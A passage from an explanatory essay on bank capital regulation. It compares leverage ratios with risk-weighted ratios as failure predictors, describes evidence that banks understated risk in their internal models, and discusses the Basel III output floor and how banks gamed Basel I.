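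Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed some of them towards riskier assets that only risk weights would capture. Or risk weights may work better for small banks, whose business is easier to measure. Kwak attributes the reversal to sample size, but that can't explain why one ratio predicted failure better than the other, since each needs only a single coefficient.

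Sample size does matter for models that combine several indicators. Haldane and Madouros built one from five indicators that supervisors commonly use, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. For each sample size, they fitted it to 10,000 random samples of the American banks and used it to predict failures among roughly 4,300 others. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. With samples of 1,000, it did better than the equal-chance guess but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

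This is overfitting, though the smallest samples made it almost inevitable. About one bank in twenty failed, so a sample of 100 banks contains only around five failures for estimating the importance of five indicators. A real supervisor would have the records of all 8,500 banks.

### Eleven measures and a decision tree

Aikman and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven measures and 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. For each measure, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the failed banks from the survivors. A good cut-off has a high hit rate (the share of failed banks it flags) and a low false-alarm rate (the share of survivors it flags). The table gives the difference between the two rates for eight of the measures. The difference would be 100 for a perfect measure and 0 for a useless one.

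| Measure at the end of 2006 | Warns of failure when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | 40 |
| Wholesale funding | above $177 billion | 40 |
| Retail loans divided by retail deposits | above 1.42 | 34 |
| Market value of shares divided by risk-weighted assets | below 16.8% | 30 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio (Basel I) | below 8.72% | 22 |
| Growth in assets over one year | above 11.2% | 20 |
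| Net stable funding ratio | below 1.02 | 14 |
| Liquid assets divided by total assets | below 0.04 | 14 |

Wholesale funding is money borrowed from other financial firms and markets instead of from ordinary savers, and these lenders tend to withdraw it quickly. The net stable funding ratio, which became part of Basel III, is a more refined version of the same idea. It weights each class of asset and liability by how easily it could be sold or withdrawn. It did much worse at predicting bank failure than the crude figures.

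Simplicity doesn't explain the whole ranking. Asset growth and the share of liquid assets are as simple as any other measure in the table, and both did poorly. The results also overstate every measure's accuracy, because Aikman and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same banks they tested it on.

Banks fail for different reasons, so they went on to combine four of the better measures in a fast-and-frugal tree. This is a short series of yes-or-no questions, any of which can settle the matter. Doctors have used one to decide which patients with a suspected heart attack need intensive care. The tree for banks works like this:

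1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, the bank gets a red flag. If not, go on.
2. Is the market value of its shares below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets? If so, red flag. If not, go on.
3. Is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, green flag. If not, go on.
4. Are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, red flag. If not, green flag.

The American bank Wachovia went through all four questions. It passed the first two, with a leverage ratio of 5.6% and shares worth 20.4% of its risk-weighted assets. It had too much wholesale funding to get a green flag at the third question, but it got one at the fourth, with loans of 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia then failed, partly because it had lent heavily to borrowers with poor credit, which none of the questions covers.

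The tree red-flagged UBS, a Swiss bank that needed a rescue, at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. UBS would have comfortably passed the second and fourth questions. A regression would have let those strengths offset some of the weakness, but the tree doesn't use them once it has raised a red flag.

Over the whole sample, the tree caught 82% of the failures but flagged half of the survivors. The leverage ratio alone caught 74% of failures and flagged 35% of survivors, so it performs better if misses and false alarms matter equally, as Aikman and colleagues acknowledge. On these figures, the tree is better only for a supervisor who minds an extra percentage point of missed failures nearly twice as much as an extra point of false alarms. Many supervisors would, if a false alarm leads to an inspection and a miss leads to a taxpayer bailout.

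Aikman and colleagues also compared trees with logistic regressions that used the same measures. They fitted both to a random 70% of the banks, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. With all four measures, the regression beat a tree built by algorithm but did not beat the tree above, which they had designed by judgement. When they left out wholesale funding, the algorithm-built tree beat the regression. The two methods did about equally well overall, and a regression on four measures is itself not very complex. In the 2021 journal version, Aikman and colleagues conclude that simple approaches can "usefully complement" complex ones, a much more modest claim than that regulators should replace complex approaches with simple ones.

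### Capital rules tested on simulated losses

Because the 2006 ratios came from Basel I, those comparisons couldn't show how internal models perform. Aikman and colleagues used a simulation to study this. They took the yearly default rates of companies in each credit-rating class from 1920 to 2011 and joined random ten-year blocks of this record to make 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 periods long. They then simulated a bank with a loan book like those of four big British banks in each history under Basel I's flat 8% charge, Basel II's ratings-based standard method, and the internal-model approach. For the internal model, the bank estimated each class's default rate from the previous five years and put it into the official formula, which is meant to let losses exceed capital only once in a thousand years.

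| Share of years in which losses exceeded capital | Basel I | Basel II standard method | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loan book | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Loans rated B | 1.2% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Loans rated CCC to C | 30% | 18.7% | 6.4% |

Across the whole loan book, the internal model failed ten times as often as its design allowed because it estimated default rates from a short span of recent data. After five years with few defaults, the estimated rates and the required capital were both low, and then defaults surged. Afterwards, the model set required capital far above what the bank needed.

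The internal model also required only about two-thirds as much capital on average, so the simple rules might have done better merely because they were stricter. Aikman and colleagues separated complexity from strictness more cleanly than most studies of capital rules do. They scaled the standard method down until it required the same average capital as the internal model, and it still did better.

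The internal model did perform better on the riskiest loans, those rated CCC to C. Defaults there are common enough for five years of data to be informative, and a charge of 8% or 12% is far too low. But the model also required two to three times as much capital on these loans, which explains part of its advantage.

The model also did better with more data, and with about 20 years of defaults it met its target of one failure in a thousand years. But a longer record makes the model slower to adjust when the economy changes permanently. Basel II required banks to use more than five years of data if they had a relevant longer record. It also barred them from entering an estimated default rate below 0.03% into the formula. Aikman and colleagues left that floor out of these results, and restoring it made the model perform noticeably better on loans rated BB and above. The headline result therefore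 comes from a weaker model than Basel II allowed.

Aikman and colleagues also tested the rules on an artificial process, making its tails fatter while keeping its average and variance fixed, so that long calms ended in rarer but more extreme losses. The internal model did worse as the tails got fatter. The best results came from using the model with a floor that stopped any estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average. With this floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated B or better, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standard method.

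None of the simulated banks tried to game its rule, so the results leave out that risk for simple and complex rules alike.

Haldane and Madouros found that complex models of market prices also need a lot of data. They generated artificial share returns from a formula in which each day's volatility depends on recent shocks and recent volatility, then used models of varying complexity to forecast that volatility. A model with the correct formula needed more than 100,000 days of returns, or about 400 years, to estimate the formula's parameters well enough to beat a much simpler model. They also forecast losses on real portfolios of American shares from 2005 to 2012, and the simple model's advantage grew as they added shares.

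### Other horizons and other crises

In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) compared how well three capital ratios predicted failure among insured American commercial banks from 1989 to 1993, using more than 62,000 yearly observations. Two of the ratios were simple: the leverage ratio and capital divided by gross revenue. The third was risk-weighted. The simple ratios predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years, but the risk-weighted ratio tended to do better over longer periods.

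The likely reason is that losses have usually reduced a bank's capital by its last year or two, so any ratio with capital as the numerator will have fallen. Risk weights can give a warning earlier, while the dangerous loans are still being repaid. Estrella and colleagues therefore proposed the simple ratios as a backstop to risk weights rather than a replacement, since they are easy to calculate and good at signalling that a supervisor must act soon. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that each ratio's predictive power also varied between banks, which may be why studies of different samples disagree.

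*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers a much longer period, following most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Before failing, banks typically had rising losses, falling capital and a growing reliance on expensive funding from outside their ordinary depositors. These signs appear in published accounts, and Correia and colleagues conclude that simple accounting figures make failures highly predictable. American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags* lists rapid growth over the preceding decade as another of their warning signs, which may be why a single year's growth was such a poor predictor in 2006. Runs mattered less than is commonly thought. According to Correia, Luck and Verner's *Why Do Banks Fail?*, most runs hit banks that were already weak, and depositors seem slow to react to bad news.

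This evidence partly answers the complaint that the case for simple measures rests on one crisis. It shows that simple figures predict well, but not that complex ones would predict no better. The useful signs here are also trends in several figures, which a fixed minimum for one ratio would miss.

Studies disagree on whether machine learning, which searches for patterns too irregular for an ordinary regression, predicts crises better than logistic regression. These studies cover crises in whole countries, not failures of single banks. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019) tested several machine learning methods on about 45 years of data from advanced economies. The algorithms fitted past crises very closely, but logistic regression was better at predicting crises outside the data used for fitting. Bluwstein and colleagues, using data from 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, found that most of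 their algorithms beat logistic regression on new cases. Both results may be right, since a longer record gives a flexible method more crises to learn from, though the studies also differ in other ways. Even in the second study, the most important inputs were simple ones, credit growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the algorithms did better because they combined them in complicated ways.

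### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, failed in March 2023. Its parent group had reported both standard ratios well above the minimums at the end of 2022, with a leverage ratio of about 8% and a risk-weighted ratio of about 12%.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into government-backed bonds. These carried low risk weights because default was very unlikely, but their prices fell when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. The loss on bonds recorded this way had reached about $15 billion, against shareholders' equity of about $16 billion, and neither ratio included it. Subtracting the loss would have cut the leverage ratio from about 8% to about 1%, ignoring tax.

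The simpler and more complex ratios use the same capital figure, and the error at Silicon Valley Bank was in that figure, so it made no difference which ratio was used. Other simple figures did show the danger. The group's annual accounts gave the market value of its bonds alongside their cost. Its assets had roughly tripled in two years, and around nine-tenths of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. After the bank announced a loss on selling some of its bonds, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits.

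Those figures look more decisive in hindsight than they would have at the time. American banks together had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022, and nearly all of them survived, so a rule based on such losses alone would have raised many false alarms. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual in combining a very large loss with depositors who had strong reasons to run.

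Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have since tried to combine both dangers in one measure, Economic Capital, which estimates the present value of a bank's assets, liabilities and operating costs. According to Souchet, in *NY Fed Economists Propose New Measure of Bank Solvency*, they argue that conventional measures don't fully capture changes in interest rates or the way weak solvency and deposit runs reinforce each other. Hirtle and Plosser (2025), in *Economic Capital*, report that the new measure identifies failing banks earlier and more accurately than conventional ones.

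This result counts against any general claim that simple measures predict best. Economic Capital is harder for an outsider to check than a leverage ratio, because calculating a present value requires assumptions about future payments and interest rates. Its extra detail covers a danger that both standard ratios left out, whereas risk weights mostly refine the treatment of a danger that the leverage ratio already covers crudely. But Hirtle and Plosser tested their own measure on past failures, and no bank has yet had a reason to manage its accounts around it.

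### From predictor to rule

The results for large banks justify making the leverage ratio the main rule only if the ratio also predicts failure in crises unlike the last one and keeps doing so once banks know that their regulator is watching it.

The first step rests on thin evidence for very large banks. The 42 failures in Aikman and colleagues' sample happened within three years and had related causes, so they are weaker evidence than 42 independent failures would be. Few of these banks formally defaulted, because governments stepped in first. Whether a bank counted as a failure therefore depended partly on how much help its government gave, and Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that the classification took some judgement. They also expect future crises to differ. The American record since 1863 gives some reassurance, but mostly about smaller banks.

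The second problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a signal once people are judged by it. Comparisons of how well the two ratios predict bank failure fit this pattern closely.

| Contest | What regulators already required | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Large global banks, 2006 | The risk-weighted ratio in most countries | Leverage ratio |
| American banks, 2006 | Both ratios | Risk-weighted ratio |
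| American banks, 1989–93 | Simple capital ratios since 1981, risk weights only from about 1990 | Neither over two years, risk-weighted ratio beyond that |

The leverage ratio was clearly the better predictor only where most banks had no leverage limit to meet. Bank size could also explain the difference between the first two rows of the table. But Aikman and colleagues found that among large banks, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well for the American ones, which did have a limit. That comparison is between banks of roughly similar size in the same crisis, so it is better evidence for Goodhart's law than the table is.

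Haldane and Madouros accept the objection and answer it by putting the two ratios on a more equal footing, so that a bank that games one is still constrained by the other. If the hypothetical bank with 5 of capital and 100 of assets swaps all its mortgages for company loans, its leverage ratio stays at 5%, but its risk-weighted ratio drops from 7.4% to 5%. If it instead lowers the risk weight on its mortgages, its risk-weighted ratio rises but its leverage ratio stays the same. The pair fails only when neither ratio reflects the danger, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

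Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will game any rule that costs them money, and that regulators can spot gaming more easily when the rule is simple. They add that simple regulation can use more than one number, and offer their tree as an example of combining a few simple measures. They don't test either claim. Some of the tree's questions would also make odd rules. A $177 billion limit on wholesale funding would hardly affect a small bank that borrowed everything from the markets, but would restrict a very large bank that borrowed only a modest share that way.

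These comparisons don't determine how strict a rule should be either. Haldane and Madouros calculate that a leverage ratio of about 4% would have minimised the two kinds of error in their sample, while guarding the largest banks against failure would have taken more than 7%. Basel III's basic minimum is 3%. Choosing between these figures means deciding how much extra capital sound banks should hold to prevent one more failure.

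A better reply to Goodhart's law, at least for capital, is that a rule can go on protecting banks after its measure has stopped identifying the weak ones, as long as banks don't take on enough extra risk to cancel the protection. If every bank had capital equal to exactly 5% of its assets, the leverage ratio would be the same everywhere and couldn't help predict which banks would fail, but the capital would still absorb losses.

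## How banks used their own risk models to set capital

Aikman and colleagues tested internal models using simulated banks that reported their estimates honestly, but real banks know that a lower estimate of a loan's risk also lowers the capital they need. Basel II let large banks supply such estimates for ordinary loans from 2007, and economists have since compared the estimates banks gave their supervisors with what happened to the loans.

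### Four estimates and one formula

Under the internal-model approach, four numbers describe a loan to a company:

- Probability of default (*PD*) is the chance that the company defaults within a year.
- Loss given default (*LGD*) is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose.
- Exposure at default (*EAD*) is the amount the company would owe at that point.
- Maturity (*M*) is roughly how many years the loan has left to run.

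Banks on the "advanced" version estimate all four. Banks on the "foundation" version estimate only the PD and use the regulator's standard values for the rest, such as an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years for an ordinary unsecured loan. Basel II's formula turns the four numbers into required capital:

$$\text{Capital} = 1.06 \times EAD \times LGD \times \left[N\!\left(\frac{G(PD)+\sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)-PD\right] \times \frac{1+(M-2.5)\,b}{1-1.5\,b}$$

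*N(x)* is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. *G* reverses it, so *G*(0.999) is the point with 99.9% of the curve below it. *R* and *b* depend only on the PD, and to a very close approximation they are:

$$R = 0.12 + 0.12\,e^{-50\,PD} \qquad\qquad b = (0.11852 - 0.05478 \ln PD)^2$$

Here *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula assumes a company defaults when its fortunes fall below a certain level, *G(PD)*. These depend partly on the economy, which all borrowers share, and partly on the company's own luck. *R* measures how much the economy matters, and *G*(0.999) represents an economy so bad that it should occur once in a thousand years. The term beginning with *N* is therefore the company's probability of default in such a year. The formula subtracts the ordinary PD because banks should cover average losses out of interest and reserves. The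 last fraction, which uses *b*, raises the requirement for longer loans, whose borrowers have more time to weaken. The Basel Committee added the factor of 1.06 to keep total capital in the banking system roughly where it had been.

The table applies the formula to an unsecured loan of €10 million, using the standard LGD and maturity.

| | PD of 0.38% | PD of 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default in the thousand-year slump | 8.3% | 9.7% |
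| Loss in that slump beyond the average, as a share of the loan | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Risk weight | 65% | 73% |
| Required capital | €519,000 | €585,000 |

The standard approach gives a company without a credit rating a risk weight of 100%, so the same loan would need €800,000.

If the true PD is 0.49%, reporting 0.38% saves the bank €66,000 of capital. With the full €585,000, it could lend about €11.3 million to companies like this one instead of €10 million. A supervisor would struggle to notice the understatement, because among 1,000 such companies the lower figure implies 3.8 defaults a year and the higher one 4.9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

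The saving is proportionally largest for safe borrowers. Cutting the estimate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the required capital by about a quarter, but cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers it by only about 5%.

### The same company at two German banks

The 0.38% figure is the median estimate in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a study of German lending that uses the central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 applied to use internal models. These were the largest banks and accounted for about half of the loans.

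Banks had to move their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, under a plan agreed with their supervisor. The supervisor had to approve the model for each portfolio before it moved, and the whole process usually took about five years. Banks couldn't pick individual loans to move or move a portfolio back. Portfolios awaiting approval stayed on the standard approach, which gave nearly all German companies a flat 100% risk weight because very few had credit ratings. Banks still reported a probability of default for these loans, but it had no effect on their capital.

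Behn and colleagues could therefore compare the PDs that two banks reported for the same company in the same year, when one bank's loan had moved to the new rules and the other's had not yet moved. The PD concerns the company, not the terms of the loan, so both banks should have reported similar figures. On average, the PD was 22% to 29% lower where it determined capital. In the worked example, 0.38% is 22% lower than 0.49%.

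Averages over all the loans of these 45 banks make it unlikely that the lower estimates were the correct ones.

| | Awaiting approval | Under internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 1.9–2.6% | 2.1–3.0% |
| Average risk weight implied by the formula | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

In an earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) found that the models underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. That is a large error when only 2% to 3% of these borrowers defaulted in a year. The error appeared in every year, in both recession and recovery, so an unexpected slump can't explain it. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, estimates matched defaults closely in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

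Poor modelling is also an unlikely explanation. Supervisors approved the best models first, and these predicted which borrowers would default better than those still awaiting approval. They ranked companies well but underestimated the overall level of risk.

Regulators had meant the internal-model approach to be slightly less strict, to repay banks for the cost of building risk systems. If the loans still waiting to move to internal models had moved with their existing risk estimates, their average risk weight would have fallen only from 61.6% to 59%. Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company and found that risk weights were 6.5 percentage points lower under internal models, beyond this intended discount.

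### Did the banks know?

Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same company in the same year. A bank that does this probably knows more about the risk than it has told its supervisor, although a bank with few competitors can also charge a high rate on a safe loan. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only about 11,800 of more than 200,000 yearly observations.

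The banks may also have misjudged the risk through a winner's curse. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk will tend to win, and only its estimate enters the register. The loans on a bank's books would then look too safe even if no bank had deliberately understated the risk. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but a bank that underestimated the risk should have offered lower interest rates, and these banks charged higher ones.

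Evidence on incentives is harder to explain innocently. Behn and colleagues sorted the internal-model loans into four equal groups by reported PD.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, from reported PD | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
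| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where doing so saved the most capital. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts many underestimates in the lowest-risk group. But honest errors would also put many overestimates in the highest-risk group, and banks understated the risk there too.

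For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital estimated a lower probability of default (PD) than banks with more. Among loans from the best-capitalised banks, those with capital ratios above 16.7%, the understatement disappeared and even reversed. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also gave lower estimates. The largest of the 45 banks understated PDs less than the others, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

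Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76% of the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans. The figure is rough because it relies on defaults in five particular years, whereas banks are supposed to estimate long-run averages.

The problem came from new loans. Banks don't seem to have lowered the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which supervisors would have noticed. But default rates on loans made in the year after the reform exceeded the banks' estimates by more than those on loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still on the standard approach showed no such change. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to feed "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, into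 the models when it would raise their capital requirements.

In the 2015 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues suggested that simpler rules might make financial regulation work better. In the journal version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) concluded more narrowly that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it, and that sophisticated rules may have undesired effects "if strategic misbehavior is difficult to detect".

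### Evidence from other countries

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell, on average, from 51.5% to 48.6% of total assets. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

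A bank's risk weights can fall without manipulation if it moves into safer loans, measures the same loans more accurately, or makes honest mistakes in its models. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore looked for patterns they would expect only if banks were manipulating the weights. They found that the fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks. It was smaller in countries with strong external auditing and larger where a supervisor oversaw many banks using internal models.

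They also examined banks that failed or needed rescuing between 2007 and 2010. At banks using the older rules, average risk weights rose before failure, as they should. Risk weights did not rise at banks using their own models, and they fell at the weakly capitalised banks in that group.

This evidence is weaker than the German study's because it comes from whole balance sheets. Few banks published enough detail to show whether they had switched to safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loan, their sample shrank to 148 observations, and the average fall was no longer statistically significant in one of their two tests. The fall remained among weakly capitalised banks. Countries with strong auditors probably differ in other ways too. In the journal version, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) conclude that modelling choices and better measurement can't explain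 the whole decline. Both could still explain some of it.

In a loan syndicate, several banks share a loan to one borrower, so their estimates of the borrower's risk should agree closely. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than others in the same syndicates. Their estimates were also worse at explaining the loans' interest rates, so they contained less information. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, reports that average probabilities of default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

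Plosser and Santos found the largest bias in large, risky and opaque loans, whereas the German banks understated risk most for their safest borrowers. Banks may understate risk where doing so saves the most capital in one setting, and where supervisors are least likely to notice in another. But an explanation based on incentives that fits both results makes less precise predictions than either study alone suggests.

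### One portfolio, many answers

Supervisors have also tested the models directly by asking different banks to assess the same borrowers. In a 2010 exercise cited by Mariathasan and Merrouche, Britain's Financial Services Authority found that banks' models implied a wide range of capital requirements for the same portfolio.

The Basel Committee ran a larger exercise in 2013, in which 32 big banks assessed a common set of governments, banks and large companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The Committee then calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would change, from a starting point of 10%, if it used the group's median estimates instead of its own. The ratio would have changed by less than 1 percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by about 2 percentage points up or down for the most extreme. The Committee also examined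 banks' actual loan books and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to differences in what they held.

Most of these borrowers almost never default, so nobody can say which bank was right. The exercise measures how much freedom banks have in choosing their estimates. It can't distinguish a bank that deliberately skewed its estimates from one that honestly disagreed, and if all the banks had skewed their estimates equally, they would have looked perfectly consistent.

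### The defence of internal models

The rules that internal models replaced also underestimated some risks. Under Basel II's standard approach, securities with the highest credit ratings had a risk weight of only 20%. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. A bank that followed the regulator's weights could therefore have held almost no capital against some of the worst assets of the crisis. Internal models would have done better only if banks had recognised that the ratings were too high, and the fact that many banks bought the securities suggests that they often did not.

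There is also some evidence that model-based ratios are useful in normal times. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights: evidence from 2007-10*, an earlier version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's paper, found that among banks on Basel II rules, the risk-weighted ratio predicted bank failure better than the leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low. The leverage ratio was the better predictor when that risk was high, which is when supervisors most need capital rules to work.

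A third argument is that supervisors can find bad models and fix them. The European Central Bank (ECB) tested this between 2016 and 2021 in its Targeted Review of Internal Models. Its inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 large euro-area banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB let the banks keep using their models but made them correct the faults, and in some cases imposed limits until they did. The corrections increased risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the portfolios concerned, and lowered the banks' average capital ratio by about 0.7 percentage points.

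If the faults had been random, correcting them should have raised some requirements and lowered others, with little net effect. The large increase is therefore consistent with the German evidence. But inspectors have less reason to pursue errors that make a bank hold too much capital, so part of the increase may reflect which errors they chose to correct.

The review supports the view that determined supervisors can correct models, but it took about five years and began nine years after European banks started using these models for loans. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, that each model covered too few defaults to prove a bank's estimates were biased, and that supervisors did not see the interest rates on the loans.

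### The output floor

Basel III's output floor limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement, without anyone having to judge whether a model is biased. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's weights would give.

For a bank that holds only loans like the one in the worked example, each with a standard weight of 100%, the floor is €580,000 of capital per €10 million lent. Understating the PD would then reduce required capital by €5,000 per loan instead of €66,000, ignoring Basel III's changes to the formula itself.

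Countries have been slow to apply the floor in full. The Basel Committee planned to reach 72.5% in 2027 but postponed this to 2028. The European Union's floor began at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026 and is scheduled to reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, it would not affect the example loan. Britain set January 2027 as its starting date. Canada stopped at 67.5% in 2025 and postponed further increases indefinitely. The United States already makes its largest banks meet the full standardised requirement if it is higher than the one from their models. Its regulators proposed in 2023 to drop internal models for loans, but had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

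The EU has also weakened the floor for the borrowers whose risk German banks understated most. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor can give a company without a credit rating a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. The floor, which limits what banks can gain from their own estimates, therefore depends partly on those estimates. Both PD estimates in the example qualify, which lowers the floor from €580,000 to €377,000 even at 72.5%.

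Colliard (2015) instead proposes penalizing banks that report low risk weights and then suffer abnormal losses. Regulators already do this with models of trading losses. He argues that measures that ignore risk, such as the leverage ratio, are counterproductive here because the problem is banks hiding what they believe about their risks, not uncertainty in the models. He acknowledges that the penalty works less well for rare, extreme losses. A bank can understate this risk for decades before the losses arrive, and by then it may be unable to pay a fine.

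### Complexity or self-reporting

The German comparison is strong evidence about incentives because the banks being compared differed in so little else. Both ran elaborate models and estimated the same quantity for the same company, but only one could hold less capital by reporting a lower number. Modelling complexity itself therefore can't explain the gap of 22% to 29%. Behn and colleagues also say that their paper is not about the complexity of models per se.

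Complexity could still have made the understatement harder to catch, since many banks had more than 100 models for supervisors to check. If complexity had this effect, banks on the advanced version, which had four estimates to adjust, should have understated their risk more than banks on the foundation version. The evidence is mixed. In Germany, loans on the advanced version generally had lower risk weights and higher losses, but the estimated probabilities of default were further off on the foundation version in three of the five years. The differences also tended not to be statistically significant under the strictest controls. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no extra fall in risk weights at banks with approval for the advanced version, though few portfolios in their sample used it.

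A cleaner test would keep the detailed formula but have someone other than the bank supply the estimates. If defaults then matched the estimates, self-reporting would be the main fault. Nobody has tried this test on these loans. Behn and colleagues doubt that outside estimates would solve the problem, because banks would still change their lending to suit whatever model the supervisor used.

None of these studies measures whether the internal-model approach did more harm than good. In Germany, the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't, and some of the extra loans may have been worth making.

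A simple rule can also rely on self-reporting. For example, regulators could require each bank to hold capital equal to twenty times its own forecast of next year's losses. Like Basel II, this rule would reward banks for forecasting low losses.

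## What happened when simple bank rules took effect

If a rule doesn't use a bank's own risk estimates, the bank gains nothing by understating its risk. But it may still gain by changing which assets it holds, or by moving assets where the rule doesn't count them. Banks did both under Basel I, and some have bought riskier assets under the leverage limits that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis.

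### How banks got round Basel I

Under Basel I, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of what it lent to almost any company, however safe. In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist, described two ways banks responded. One was to shed the safest of the loans with the same risk weight and keep the riskier ones, which earned more for the same capital. The other was securitisation, in which a special-purpose vehicle buys the loans with money it raises by selling bonds. The bank often took the first losses on the loans because investors wanted someone else to bear them.

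The capital a bank needed then depended on the legal form of the deal. The table shows how American rules of the late 1990s treated loans totaling 100, on which losses would almost never exceed 5.

| Arrangement | Losses the bank bears | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps the loans | All | 8 |
| The bank sells the loans to a vehicle and promises to cover the first 5 of losses | First 5 | 5 |
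| The vehicle makes the loans itself and the bank guarantees the first 5 of losses | First 5 | 0.4 |

In the third case the bank had never owned the loans, so its guarantee counted as an ordinary exposure of 5 and required capital of 0.4 (8% of 5). The bank carried almost the same risk in all three cases but needed twenty times as much capital in the first as in the third.

By March 1998, the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion outstanding in securitisations of loans other than mortgages, equal to roughly a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Jones didn't think all of this was harmful, because when the 8% capital requirement was far too high for a safe loan, securitisation let banks keep lending to borrowers they would otherwise have lost to less regulated competitors.

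Basel I coincided with a rise in the average reported capital ratio at large banks in the Group of Ten countries, from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the Basel Committee, had to consider how far banks had offset such gains by moving into riskier assets with the same risk weight or by using deals like those in the table. The ratio doesn't account for either practice, so its rise doesn't show how much safer the banks became.

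American regulators closed most of the gap between the second and third arrangements in 2001 by writing more detailed rules on guarantees and retained losses. Basel II later added a framework for securitisation. Some of the complexity that people now complain about is therefore a response to banks gaming a simple rule.

### Leverage limits and risk-taking

American regulators set their first uniform capital minimums in 1981, at 5.5% or 6% of total assets depending on which kinds of capital counted. Economists predicted that banks would swap safe assets for risky ones. In 1987 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that some had cut their holdings of liquid, low-risk assets. But the only statistical test from that time, by Furlong in 1988, compared 24 banks that fell short of the new standard with 75 that met it and found no significant difference in how their risk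 changed. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, point out that the old limit was a poor test because it rarely constrained banks.

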